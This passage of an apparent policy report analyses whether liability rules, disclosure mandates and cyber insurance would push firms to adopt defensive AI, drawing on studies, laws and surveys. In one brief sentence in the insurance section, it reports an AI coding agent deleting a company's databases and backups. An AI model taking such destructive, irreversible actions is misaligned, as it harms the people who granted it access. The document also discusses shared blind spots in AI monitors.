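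There is little evidence on how many firms avoid scanning for this reason, but lawyers take the risk seriously. Covington advises companies to have a "defensible" way of deciding which flaws to fix first, and the law firm Hogan Lovells warns that claimants can use a company's own AI policies as evidence of the standard it should have met. Such advice could lead firms to manage their records more carefully rather than to scan less.

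This problem could shrink over time. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a tug owner could not escape liability by failing to receive the forecast. Similarly, once courts expect large software makers to scan, a maker that didn't scan will be almost as easy to sue as one that scanned and ignored the results. If claimants had a 50% chance of winning in both cases, fixing 100 of the 300 flaws would reduce expected damages from $150,000 to $100,000. Liability therefore discourages scanning most now, while scanning is useful but courts don't yet expect it.

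Strict liability also reduces the incentive to stay ignorant of flaws, because the maker pays whether or not it knew about them. Under the EU Directive, a scan could still help a claimant prove the defect or show that it was discoverable, but the maker would gain much less from ignorance than under a negligence rule.

Legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, is one possible remedy. Covington suggests that companies consider holding practice exercises for AI-related incidents under privilege so that people can speak openly. Privilege is less suitable for scanning. After the 2019 Capital One breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an investigator's report, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. That argument would apply even more strongly to a weekly scan. Privilege can also slow repairs if lawyers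 restrict who may see the list of flaws, and it protects firms equally whether or not they fix those flaws.

A better remedy would protect only firms that scan for flaws and fix them. Courts could exclude scan results as evidence of negligence if the firm had repaired actively exploited flaws within days and dealt with the rest in a sensible order. Similarly, under American law, claimants generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, and the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that discover, report and promptly correct their own violations. In the example, if protection kept the claimants' chance of winning at 10%, fixing the first 100 flaws would reduce expected damages from $30,000 to $20,000. A deadline for every flaw would be a mistake, because a firm that couldn't meet it would again face less liability if it didn't scan.

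### Small makers, open source and unclear standards

Critics of software liability worry about small makers, and AI has made that concern more pressing because it lets more people build software. Januschewsky, a communications consultant in Austria, builds software with Claude Code and plans to start testing an email app with other users in mid-December. Januschewsky thinks the Product Liability Directive matters more than the EU's AI Act for small firms that build software. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, also pointed to the costs to manufacturers, especially component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

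Exempting small makers would leave their customers with the losses, and a flaw in a small component can affect thousands of products. The Directive instead allows a small software supplier and the company that uses its component to agree that the company will not recover the cost of a claim from the supplier. The injured person can still claim from the larger company, which then has a reason to scan the component itself or require the supplier to do so. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, and that the German government considered existing contract law sufficient. A small supplier may also lack the bargaining power to get such an agreement.

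The Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This addresses the objection that volunteers would stop sharing their work if they might have to pay for its flaws. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for the flaws, which puts the cost on a business that profits from the code and can afford to repair it. That liability could also lead companies to send volunteers more AI-generated reports, which would benefit maintainers only if the companies also contributed repairs or money.

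In Januschewsky's reading, a firm that modifies an open-source program and sells it as its own product should expect to count as its maker, but a firm that uses software only internally does not. If so, the operators that Rader expects to write their own patches would not become liable as makers just by patching the programs they run.

The objection that standards are unclear is harder to answer. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI Can Courts Keep Up* notes that American law has no single federal standard of reasonable care for AI, so courts will probably assemble one from many sources. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, asked the federal government to clarify reasonable care and liability for cyber harms from advanced AI, as one of seven recommendations (CNAS, 2025). This uncertainty weakens the main advantage of negligence in the earlier table, because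 firms can't be sure that taking reasonable care will protect them from liability if they don't know what it requires. Some firms will overspend to be safe, and others will decide the effort is pointless.

Strict liability removes the need to define reasonable care, but a defect must still be defined. Nearly all large programs have vulnerabilities, and it is unclear how many of these make a product less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Directive partly addresses this by presuming a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. A maker would therefore not be liable just because a competitor used a stronger AI model, but it could be liable if that model would have found a flaw that made the maker's product unsafe.

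## Would disclosure mandates lead more firms to adopt defensive AI?

A disclosure mandate makes a firm reveal information about its security and relies on other people to react. It doesn't require a court to decide what reasonable care is or a victim to prove which breach caused a loss. Breach-notification laws make a firm tell the people whose data it lost, so that they can protect themselves or take their business elsewhere. Incident-reporting laws make a firm tell investors or officials about an attack, so that investors can reprice its shares or officials can warn other firms. Performance mandates, which are still mostly proposals, would make a firm disclose how well it defends itself, so that buyers could choose safer suppliers before a breach.

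### Telling victims

California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity thefts reported to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the fall amounts to about 2% of all identity theft.

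The result is somewhat fragile. A 2008 draft of the same study, with fewer years of data, found "no statistically significant effect", according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. The data may also understate the benefit, because people notified of a breach are probably more likely to notice and report identity theft.

Even if the 6.1% figure is right, it does not show that firms improved their security. Victims who receive a letter can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and that alone would reduce theft. An article described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* points out that some of the laws also require reports to regulators, and that the laws vary in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a firm has to act. Part of any effect could therefore come from fear of regulators or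 lawsuits.

Like liability, notification raises L in the Gordon–Loeb model. Suppose Firm A would lose a further $1 million in business if its customers learned of a breach, and that without a notification law there is a 40% chance the news would leak. The law would make that loss certain after a breach and raise Firm A's best security spending from about $457,000 to $493,000. It adds only the part of the loss that the firm could have avoided by staying quiet. Firm B would still spend nothing if notification cost it $200,000.

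How firms spend the extra money depends on the law's exemptions. Most states do not require notification if the stolen data was encrypted, which gives firms a reason to buy encryption in particular. Miller and Tucker's *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) found no fall in publicised data losses at American hospitals that used encryption, and found more losses from internal fraud and missing equipment. A similar exemption for firms that "use AI monitoring" would probably reward firms more for buying the tools than for acting on their alerts.

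### Telling investors

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would care about it. Companies may not unreasonably delay that decision. Their annual reports must also describe how they manage cyber risk and who oversees the work.

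There was a good case for requiring companies to disclose cyberattacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month of discovery, share values fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and by 3.6% for the withheld ones. Companies therefore seem to have hidden the worse attacks, though some of the larger fall may have been investors punishing them for hiding the attacks.

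The first reports under the rule contained little that an investor could use. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies in late 2024 and found that fewer than a tenth described a material effect on the business. Several companies had filed before deciding whether the incident was material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different heading for such reports. Four days is often too short to learn what an intruder took, so a cautious company reports little beyond the date of the incident and a reassurance. The annual descriptions are longer, but they cover committees and procedures. A company can write them truthfully without revealing whether it runs an AI tool or how fast its staff respond to alerts.

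Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw its four-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents. An unsigned guide, *sec cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, still lists incident reports and annual cybersecurity disclosures as current requirements.

Enforcement has weakened. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security before and after the 2020 attack carried out through its software. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a "security statement" on the company's website. The statement described good password and access practices that the SEC said did not exist. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

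Four other companies affected by the same attack did pay penalties in 2024, totalling about $7 million. Unisys paid the most, $4 million, after describing the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical when it knew of two. These cases give companies a reason not to lie about their defences, but much less reason to improve them, because a company can avoid similar penalties by publishing something vague.

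### Telling governments

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required makers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities about severe incidents affecting a product's security and about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would create a similar duty for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but it is not yet binding.

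| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | The company decides that an incident is material | Four business days | The public |
| CRA, exploited vulnerability | The maker learns that attackers are using it | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
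| CRA, severe incident | The maker learns of it | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month after that | The same |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | The operator reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |

A maker files one report, with the response team in the country of its main EU establishment. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, that team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, but may delay this for exceptional security reasons. The public does not see the reports. The maker must tell affected users separately, so customers learn what to do about a flaw but cannot easily compare makers' records.

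Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported the day before the duty began that only three in ten firms were prepared for the Act. According to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), staff must fill in a web form for each event because a company's own software cannot yet send reports directly to the platform, and a company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. The platform will not accept voluntary reports, including those about near misses, until later. That delay matters for defensive AI because only near-miss reports can show that a defence worked.

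On 1 December, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that the German government's first review found reporting was running but there were gaps in testing bodies and capacity. Keeping the process running for under three months is a modest achievement, and it doesn't yet show whether makers are finding flaws earlier or fixing them sooner.

The American rule is late. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed a legal deadline of October 2025. The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Many commenters on the proposal asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other rules. A utility can already have to report one incident to several federal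 agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions (AMPYX CYBER, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing duties (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

### Which AI tools do reports reward?

A duty to report failures gives firms a reason to prevent them, but the effect varies by type of defensive AI. Under the CRA, a software maker that finds and fixes a flaw before attackers use it has nothing to report, so it has a clear but small extra reason to scan its code.

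Detection tools are a more awkward case because they can increase the number of breaches a firm knows about and must report, even while preventing some. A tool that detects every intrusion reduces a firm's reports only if it stops a larger share of breaches than the firm used to miss, so a firm that missed 40% would need a tool that stops more than 40%. The firms that miss the most would gain the most from monitoring, but their records would also look worse after they bought it.

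Investors and customers can't judge a firm's breach record correctly because nobody knows how many breaches the firm had been missing. A disclosure rule could reduce this problem by requiring firms to state who discovered the breach and how long the intruder had been inside. A firm that caught an intruder itself in 20 minutes would then look better than one that learned of a theft from the police a year later.

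Compulsory reports to officials could also make up for a shortage of shared warnings, a benefit that does not depend on shame. Bono and Varian's arguments imply that firms contribute too little to these warnings when sharing is voluntary. CISA's Chris Butera said that "one organization's detection is another's protection." CISA's new form, released in November, asks firms to describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. If CISA quickly turned those reports into warnings that software could read, each warning would make every subscriber's AI detection tool more useful. Warnings sent weeks later as documents would help much less.

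### Publishing flaws and patching times

The best evidence that publicity can speed up security work concerns individual software flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied flaws that had passed through an American coordination centre and a public mailing list. Once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, publication would raise that chance to about 5% and cut the median wait from 34 days to 14.

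That study used data from the early 2000s, when software makers could usually fix a flaw if they chose to. Publicity works less well on people who lack time, such as the overloaded open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports. Arora and colleagues found that open-source projects released patches faster than companies did, so the shortage of time seems to have arisen, or at least become much worse, since then.

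Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, publishes how long each maker takes on average to fix the flaws the team reports. The overall average fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. Publishing these averages may have contributed little to the improvement, because makers knew the team would also publish any flaws they left unfixed.

A mandate could make operators publish similar figures, but a badly chosen measure would discourage the use of AI. Suppose a firm knows of 100 flaws and fixes 90 of them. It then buys an AI scanner, learns of 400 flaws and fixes 200. The firm now fixes more than twice as many flaws, but the share it reports as fixed falls from 90% to 50%. Median patching time would also mislead, since a firm could fix 90 trivial flaws in a day, leave ten serious ones open indefinitely and report a median of one day.

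Both problems shrink if the measure uses a list that the firm does not control. CISA already keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. A firm could publish the share of its affected machines that were still unpatched 14 days after an entry appeared. Scanning its own code would not hurt the firm's figure, and AI that tested and installed patches faster would improve it. The figure would have to come from an auditor or an automatic record, because a firm that had lost track of some machines could leave them out and report excellent results.

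### Ratings, labels and published tests

Private companies already grade other firms' security. Bitsight, for example, scans what is visible from the internet, such as outdated software and machines that send out malicious traffic, and turns the results into a score. Choi and Johnson's *The Relationship between Cybersecurity Ratings and the Risk of Hospital Data Breaches* (2021) found that American hospitals with low scores had a 14% to 33% chance of a breach in a given year. The scores are therefore informative about breach risk, but they cannot show whether anyone would respond to an alert overnight.

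Publishing a score can also change behaviour. He, Lee and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment on 7,919 American organisations (*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, 2016). They measured the spam sent from each organisation's computers, which is often a sign that attackers control some of them, and compared it with the industry's norm. The researchers gave some organisations their results privately and, for others, also published them. Publication significantly reduced spam from the organisations that had been sending the most.

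This result is encouraging because spam mostly harms other people, so an organisation has little reason of its own to stop it, yet publicity reduced it without a court or a fine. But the effect was confined to the worst offenders. Spam is also easy to count from outside, while a score for AI monitoring would have to measure something much less visible.

Publishing scores could also divert attacks to firms with low ratings, often small ones, because attackers could see which firms are weak. This matters less if attackers can afford to attack every firm.

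Labels have a mixed record. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with the well-known TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Doubtful sites had the most to gain from the seal, and the issuer did not check applicants strictly. Singapore's label for connected devices is stronger at its higher levels, which require independent laboratory tests. Even under a strict label, a product can pass in January and be unsafe by June because a new AI model has found a flaw that every tester missed. A label based on how fast the maker had repaired such flaws would stay informative for longer.

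Published attack tests come closest to measuring whether firms act on what their tools report, which is the last step of adoption. If independent testers tried 20 different attacks on each firm and passed those that caught at least 14, a firm that catches 80% of such attacks in general would pass about 91% of the time, and one that catches 50% would pass about 6% of the time. The attacks must be varied enough to count as 20 separate tests, and a firm should not choose its own testers, as suppliers do under the Common Criteria. Publishing only a pass or a broad grade would keep the details from attackers. Dental clinics could not afford such tests, but the contractors that manage computers for hundreds of clinics could, and their clients currently have almost no other way to compare them.

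### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can help attackers directly. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers and found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, because the patch revealed the flaw. A central store of unpatched flaws is more dangerous. Dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that many government agencies would learn of unpatched flaws through the CRA's 24-hour reports, and that spies or thieves might obtain this information. The final law allows delays in sharing for this reason. ENISA also had the reporting platform's code reviewed with AI before the first deadline, according to a press release from AISLE (2026), which did the review.

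Criminals have tried to use disclosure rules to pressure their victims. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not reported the gang's attack on it. The SEC's four-day reporting requirement had not yet taken effect.

Reporting incidents would cost less on average than the complaints suggest. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. That is about $400 a year for each organisation, because most would have nothing to report in most years. The cost per report would be about $6,700, based on the roughly 210,000 reports CISA expected. The timing is a bigger problem than the cost, because a report would be due in the first three days, when the people who understand the attack are trying to stop it. A small utility may have only two such people.

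*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on more than 60 interviews, found that lawyers who managed the response to a breach often told investigators not to write down their findings or recommend improvements, for fear that a claimant would obtain the document. The more a firm has to disclose, the stronger this motive becomes. An AI tool that records every alert makes it harder for lawyers to limit what is written down, so a firm worried about lawsuits might keep the tool's records only as long as the law requires. Regulators could protect the disclosure reports from use in court, as CIRCIA does, but claimants could still obtain the firm's underlying records.

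AI could also produce more disclosures than anyone can read. In February 2024, before AI was finding flaws in large numbers, NIST sharply cut back on adding severity scores and other details to its public vulnerability database because it could not keep up. A law that made firms report every flaw they knew about would repeat that failure on a larger scale and penalise the firms that searched hardest. The CRA avoids most of this by covering only vulnerabilities that attackers are using. The number of reports therefore depends on how attackers use AI rather than on how many flaws defenders find, though it could still rise sharply if AI makes attacks easier.

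## Would insurance requirements lead more firms to adopt defensive AI?

Customers and investors struggle to interpret a firm's security record, but an insurer has to try because it loses money if it misjudges the firm. Cyber insurance pays part of the cost of a breach or computer failure in return for a yearly premium. Policies typically cover the firm's own losses, such as lost sales and the cost of restoring data, and claims that others bring against it. The firm pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

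A firm usually buys insurance through a broker and answers a questionnaire about its security. Many insurers also scan the firm's systems from the internet. Insurers then decide whether to insure the firm, at what price, up to what limit and on what conditions.

In theory, insurers can act as private regulators by pooling data on losses, charging well-defended firms less and refusing the worst risks. At-Bay (2026), an American insurer that also sells security services, covers close to 40,000 businesses. Suppose that 1% of firms make a claim each year and that an AI tool halves this rate. Detecting the difference would take about 4,700 firm-years with the tool and as many without it. An insurer of At-Bay's size could collect that much data in a year if an eighth of its customers used the tool. The comparison would still be complicated by differences between firms that choose the tool and those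 that don't, and by changes to the tool's underlying model.

Even a well-informed insurer has a financial reason to require defensive AI only if the AI would reduce the losses the insurer pays. If patients cannot claim for stolen records, for example, neither a clinic nor its insurer saves money by protecting those records. Insurance can correct a firm's misjudgement of its own risk, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to prevent losses for which it isn't liable.

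### Does a discount pay for the tool?

Suppose a firm has a 5% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $2 million, and its insurance would cover all but $200,000. The insurer expects to pay $90,000 a year in claims and adds 25% for its costs and profit, so the premium is $112,500. AI monitoring would cost the firm $40,000 a year and halve the chance of a breach.

| Situation | What the tool saves the firm each year | Is it worth $40,000? |
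|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | Yes |
| Insured, with no discount for the tool | $5,000 | No |
| Insured, with a 10% discount | $16,250 | No |
| Insured, with a premium that falls in line with expected claims | $61,250 | Yes |

Without a discount, insurance stops the firm from buying a tool that it would otherwise have bought. This is moral hazard, and overcoming it would take a discount of at least 31%. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for an association of insurers, Pain and Romanosky (2026) doubt that saving $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit would persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

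Early policies mostly resembled the second row of the table. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (later published in 2019), examined how American insurers set their prices. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many used a simple flat rate. Others adjusted it for the firm's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones considered the firm's answers about security.

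Later evidence suggests that prices still did not follow risk closely. Pain and Romanosky's report includes a study by Dingchen Ning of contracts sold through one of the largest American brokers between 2019 and 2022. The scores that security companies gave each firm had no meaningful effect on its premium, although such scores help to predict incidents. Insurers relied more on what firms said about themselves, and limited their exposure mainly by capping cover. One reason may be that usually only large insurers could obtain the scores.

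Ning found no evidence that firms became riskier after buying insurance, so the moral hazard in the example may be rare. Managers may keep up their firm's defences because they fear losing their jobs, or because a breach costs the firm more than its insurance pays. According to Pain and Romanosky, payouts to small and medium-sized firms in the US, Canada and the UK average close to 70% of the cost of an incident.

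### When can an insurer insist?

Refusing cover is a stronger threat than withholding a discount. Allianz turned down an airport partly because its staff could sign in remotely with only a password. Many insurers began to demand multi-factor authentication between 2020 and 2022, when ransomware claims rose and cover became scarcer. American premiums more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023). In a survey described in Digitalisation World's *Companies relying on cyber insurance?*, 75% of respondents said their premium had risen at the last renewal.

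An insurer's requirement works only if the firm can't easily switch insurers. In the example, a requirement to use AI monitoring, with no discount, would cost the firm $35,000 a year, net of the $5,000 the tool saves it, so the firm would switch to a rival that charged the same and did not require the tool. Woods and Moore's *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020) identified market pressures as a limit on insurers' influence over security. That limit weakened for a time when cover was scarce.

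Prices have since fallen. Pain and Romanosky's figures for the growth of the world market imply that the same cover cost about a fifth less in 2025 than in 2022. In the United States, total premiums fell by 7% in 2024, to $9.14 billion, according to NAIC (2025), the association of state insurance regulators. This was the first recorded fall, and it came as the number of claims rose by almost 40%. Lower prices make insurers' discounts, as well as their threats, less effective. If the example firm's premium fell by a fifth, to $90,000, the discount needed to make monitoring worthwhile would rise from 31% to 39%.

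Insurers still ask for better security, though. In Delinea's *Identity Security Controls Become Non-Negotiable for Coverage* (2025), a survey of more than 750 security leaders, 53% said their policy required threat detection and a plan for responding to incidents, up from 40% a year earlier. Delinea sells security software, so it benefits if insurers seem strict. But the rise is plausible even while insurance prices are falling, because an insurer loses few customers by requiring something most of them already have. By that reasoning, insurers are more likely to require defensive AI after it becomes common than to drive its early adoption.

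### What insurers ask about AI

Most of insurers' new questions about AI concern the risks of a firm's own AI use rather than the use of AI for defence. At-Bay says that underwriters, the people who decide whether to insure a firm, are beginning to ask which AI tools the firm uses, what data the tools can reach and who reviews their work. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes a financial educator who listed similar concerns, along with staff training, but called the trend "directional rather than formalized". At a roundtable held by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and two technology companies, insurers and incident responders discussed monitoring data that leaves the network and setting rules for employees' use of chatbots. A firm could satisfy most of these requests without using any AI in its defence.

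Requirements for constant monitoring are more likely to spread defensive AI. At-Bay expects underwriters to treat professional monitoring as a basic requirement, as they already treat multi-factor authentication. It also advises brokers to ask how quickly clients can install emergency patches, which, like monitoring, concerns whether anyone acts on a warning. A monitoring requirement need not mention AI, because the monitoring company may use it anyway. At-Bay's service, for example, isolates machines automatically and takes an average of 12 seconds to resolve the alerts it handles without human help.

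Some evidence suggests that insurers would benefit from requiring firms to have an outside team monitor their systems and respond to alerts. Pain and Romanosky cite a Sophos study in which organisations that paid for this service had claims worth 97.5% less than those that ran detection tools themselves. Both groups had detection tools, so the difference could reflect how well people acted on the alerts. But Sophos sells the service, and customers who pay for it may be more careful in other ways. The reduction is too large to attribute to monitoring alone without a better comparison.

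At-Bay and some other insurers run the monitoring themselves. This could ease the lemons problem, because an insurer that supplies a useless tool has to pay for more breaches. Every At-Bay cyber policy also includes a separate AI tool against email fraud, so those customers don't have to buy one themselves. At-Bay says that in the tool's first year, it flagged nearly 5,000 fraudulent emails that other products had missed. That count doesn't show how many would have led to a loss.

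Many customers do not use what their insurers offer. In one survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, almost a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included any free security services. Some firms also fear that an insurer will use what it learns to raise their premium, which is a reasonable fear if a new detection tool reveals intrusions they used to miss. An insurer could reduce this fear by promising not to use the tool's findings against the firm at the next renewal, but it would then price risk less accurately.

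### Did 86% of firms get a discount for AI?

The most striking evidence that insurers already reward defensive AI comes from a Delinea survey, in which 86% of respondents said insurers had "offered" lower premiums or credits for it. Insurance News' *ID security crucial for cyber insurers* reported that insurers "provide" these reductions, and Help Net Security's *What insurers really look at in your identity controls* said that organisations had received financial incentives. But an offer might depend on buying a particular product or meeting other conditions, so some firms that were offered a reduction may not have received one. Delinea also doesn't give the size of any reduction.

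In the same survey, insurance costs had risen for 70% of respondents and fallen for only 2%. Firms could still have received discounts if the discounts were small, or if firms used them to buy more cover, since 84% had expanded theirs. Delinea adds that 64% of those whose costs fell had used AI to bring them down. That is about ten people, since 2% of the 750 respondents is 15.

In Delinea's sample, which Insurance News describes as American and British, 72% of organisations had also made a claim in the past year. NAIC counted nearly 50,000 claims in 2024 on about 4.4 million American policies, or one for every 87. The two groups are not directly comparable, because NAIC's count includes cover sold as part of other business insurance, much of it probably for small firms, but Delinea's respondents clearly don't represent the ordinary insured firm.

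The AI tools that respondents said they were adopting to lower premiums included threat detection (63%) and sign-in checks that adapt to the user's behaviour (41%). Some products of both kinds have used machine learning for years. The survey therefore supports the claim that many insurers of fairly large, security-conscious firms mention AI when they discuss price, but it does not show that a discount led any firm to buy an AI tool it would not otherwise have bought.

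### Could AI exclusions discourage AI defences?

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse to pay for losses involving generative AI. The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone, damages property or causes certain other harms, such as those from its advertising. At-Bay says that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley have sought regulators' approval for broader exclusions that apply to any use of AI.

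The January exclusions should have little effect on most defensive AI, because a mistaken response usually costs money rather than injuring anyone. Hospitals and factories have more reason to worry. If an AI tool disconnected a machine that controls medical equipment and a patient was hurt, the hospital's general liability insurer might refuse to pay.

Cyber policies matter more to most firms, and insurers have moved the other way on these. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) says that leading cyber insurers now promise to cover attacks in which criminals use AI. But the limit for AI claims can be low, for example $500,000 on a $5 million policy. The article also warns that cover often depends on an intruder getting in. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS Software used access the company had given it to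 delete the company's main databases and their backups. A policy might not pay for a loss like this because there was no intruder.

A defensive tool that shut down the wrong server would raise the same problem, which could affect adoption. In the earlier example of automatic disconnection, letting the tool act without approval cut the yearly chance of a $5 million breach from 10% to 5% but added a 20% chance of a $200,000 outage.

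| Insurance | Breach losses the firm avoids each year | Outage losses the firm bears each year | Does the firm allow automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Pays 90% of breaches and outages | $25,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Pays 90% of breaches but no outages caused by AI | $25,000 | $40,000 | No |

These figures assume that automation does not change the premium. An exclusion for AI mistakes could therefore lead a firm to buy a tool but not let it act. This would happen only if the policy paid more than 84% of breach losses. Policies for smaller firms pay about 70% on average, and at that level automation would still be worthwhile. An insurer could avoid the problem by covering outages caused by approved defensive tools, since it would save far more on breaches than it paid for outages.

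It is unclear how many cyber policies contain such exclusions. More than half of Delinea's respondents listed AI errors or failures among the main exclusions, but participants at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's roundtable said that most cyber policies do not explicitly exclude AI-enabled incidents. The two accounts may describe different events, because a criminal's use of AI and a failure of the firm's own AI can fall under separate clauses. Delinea's report is inconsistent about AI misuse. Its summary says that 42% of respondents had an exclusion for it, but the main text says that 42% thought insurers would focus on it in the next year or two.

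### When many insured firms lose at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from firms without a breach can then cover the losses of the few that have one. Correlated losses hit many insured firms at once. *Modeling Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Schwartz, 2010) identified them as one of three features that distinguish cyber risk, along with interdependent security and unequal information. It found that informal arguments for cyber insurance were much more optimistic than the formal models, many of which cast doubt on whether a market could work at all.

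Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, about $19 million is enough to cover the claims in 199 years out of 200. If one event instead strikes all the firms together once a century, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average but needs $1 billion available. If keeping money available costs 5% a year, this adds about $950 to each firm's premium in the first case and $50,000 in the second.

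Few firms would pay an extra $50,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000, so insurers limit their cover instead. Pain and Romanosky report that policies commonly exclude acts of war and failures of essential services such as power and telecommunications. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

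Defensive AI could make losses more correlated if many firms use the same model. Nagaraj and Lee show why in their Corollary 5.26. If each of N AI monitors makes errors with variance σ², and any two monitors' errors have correlation r, the average of their readings has variance

σ²[(1 − r)/N + r]

Averaging ten monitors with independent errors reduces the variance to 10% of a single monitor's. But extra copies of one model share its blind spots, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance only to 37%, and adding more can never bring it below 30%.

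Shared blind spots matter to insurers too, even though the corollary concerns monitors whose readings are combined and insured firms mostly watch their own networks separately. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI tools that each miss 5% of new attack methods. If the tools fail independently, a new method gets past about 50 of them. If all the firms use the same tool, there is a 5% chance that the method gets past every firm's defenses. The average is 50 firms in both cases, but an insurer needs far more capital in the second because all 1,000 firms could file claims at once.

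Requiring one tool could reduce an insurer's routine claims while increasing its worst possible loss. This risk already exists, since 51% of Delinea's respondents said they had to use a security product that their insurer provided or preferred. The tool itself can also cause the loss, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. An insurer could limit the risk by accepting several tools built on different models, though it would then learn less about each one.

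Nagaraj and Lee show that better detection pushes attackers towards methods a firm can't detect, and Corollary 5.25 applies this result to defensive AI. In their illustration, using AI for detection eliminates the harm that monitoring can catch but makes the irreversible harm 2.7 times as large. This increase again depends on attackers keeping their total effort fixed. Using the same AI for prevention, for example to find and remove dangerous access before an attack, eliminates the irreversible harm.

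An insurer may still prefer detection if its policies cap or exclude the largest losses, because it gains from fewer routine claims and doesn't pay for most of the catastrophic ones. This fits the emphasis on monitoring in At-Bay's advice and Delinea's survey. But insurers also have good reason to ask for monitoring because it is easier to verify than the removal of every dangerous permission.

### Should cover be compulsory?

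Insurers can influence only the firms they insure. Pain and Romanosky report that 60–70% of North American and European companies with revenue above $1 billion buy cyber insurance, compared with 10–20% of those between $10 million and $100 million and 5–10% of those below $10 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore mostly bring in small firms. It would also prevent low-risk firms from opting out, which leaves insurers with the riskiest customers. Ning found that riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance.

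Many countries require drivers to insure against the harm they do to others, but not against damage to their own cars. A similar rule for software makers and operators would help when a firm is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. If Firm B were liable for the $3 million that a breach would cost others, and had to buy insurance priced to its risk, it would spend about $83,000 on security, the best amount for society as a whole. If every firm paid the same premium regardless of risk, Firm B would spend nothing on security.

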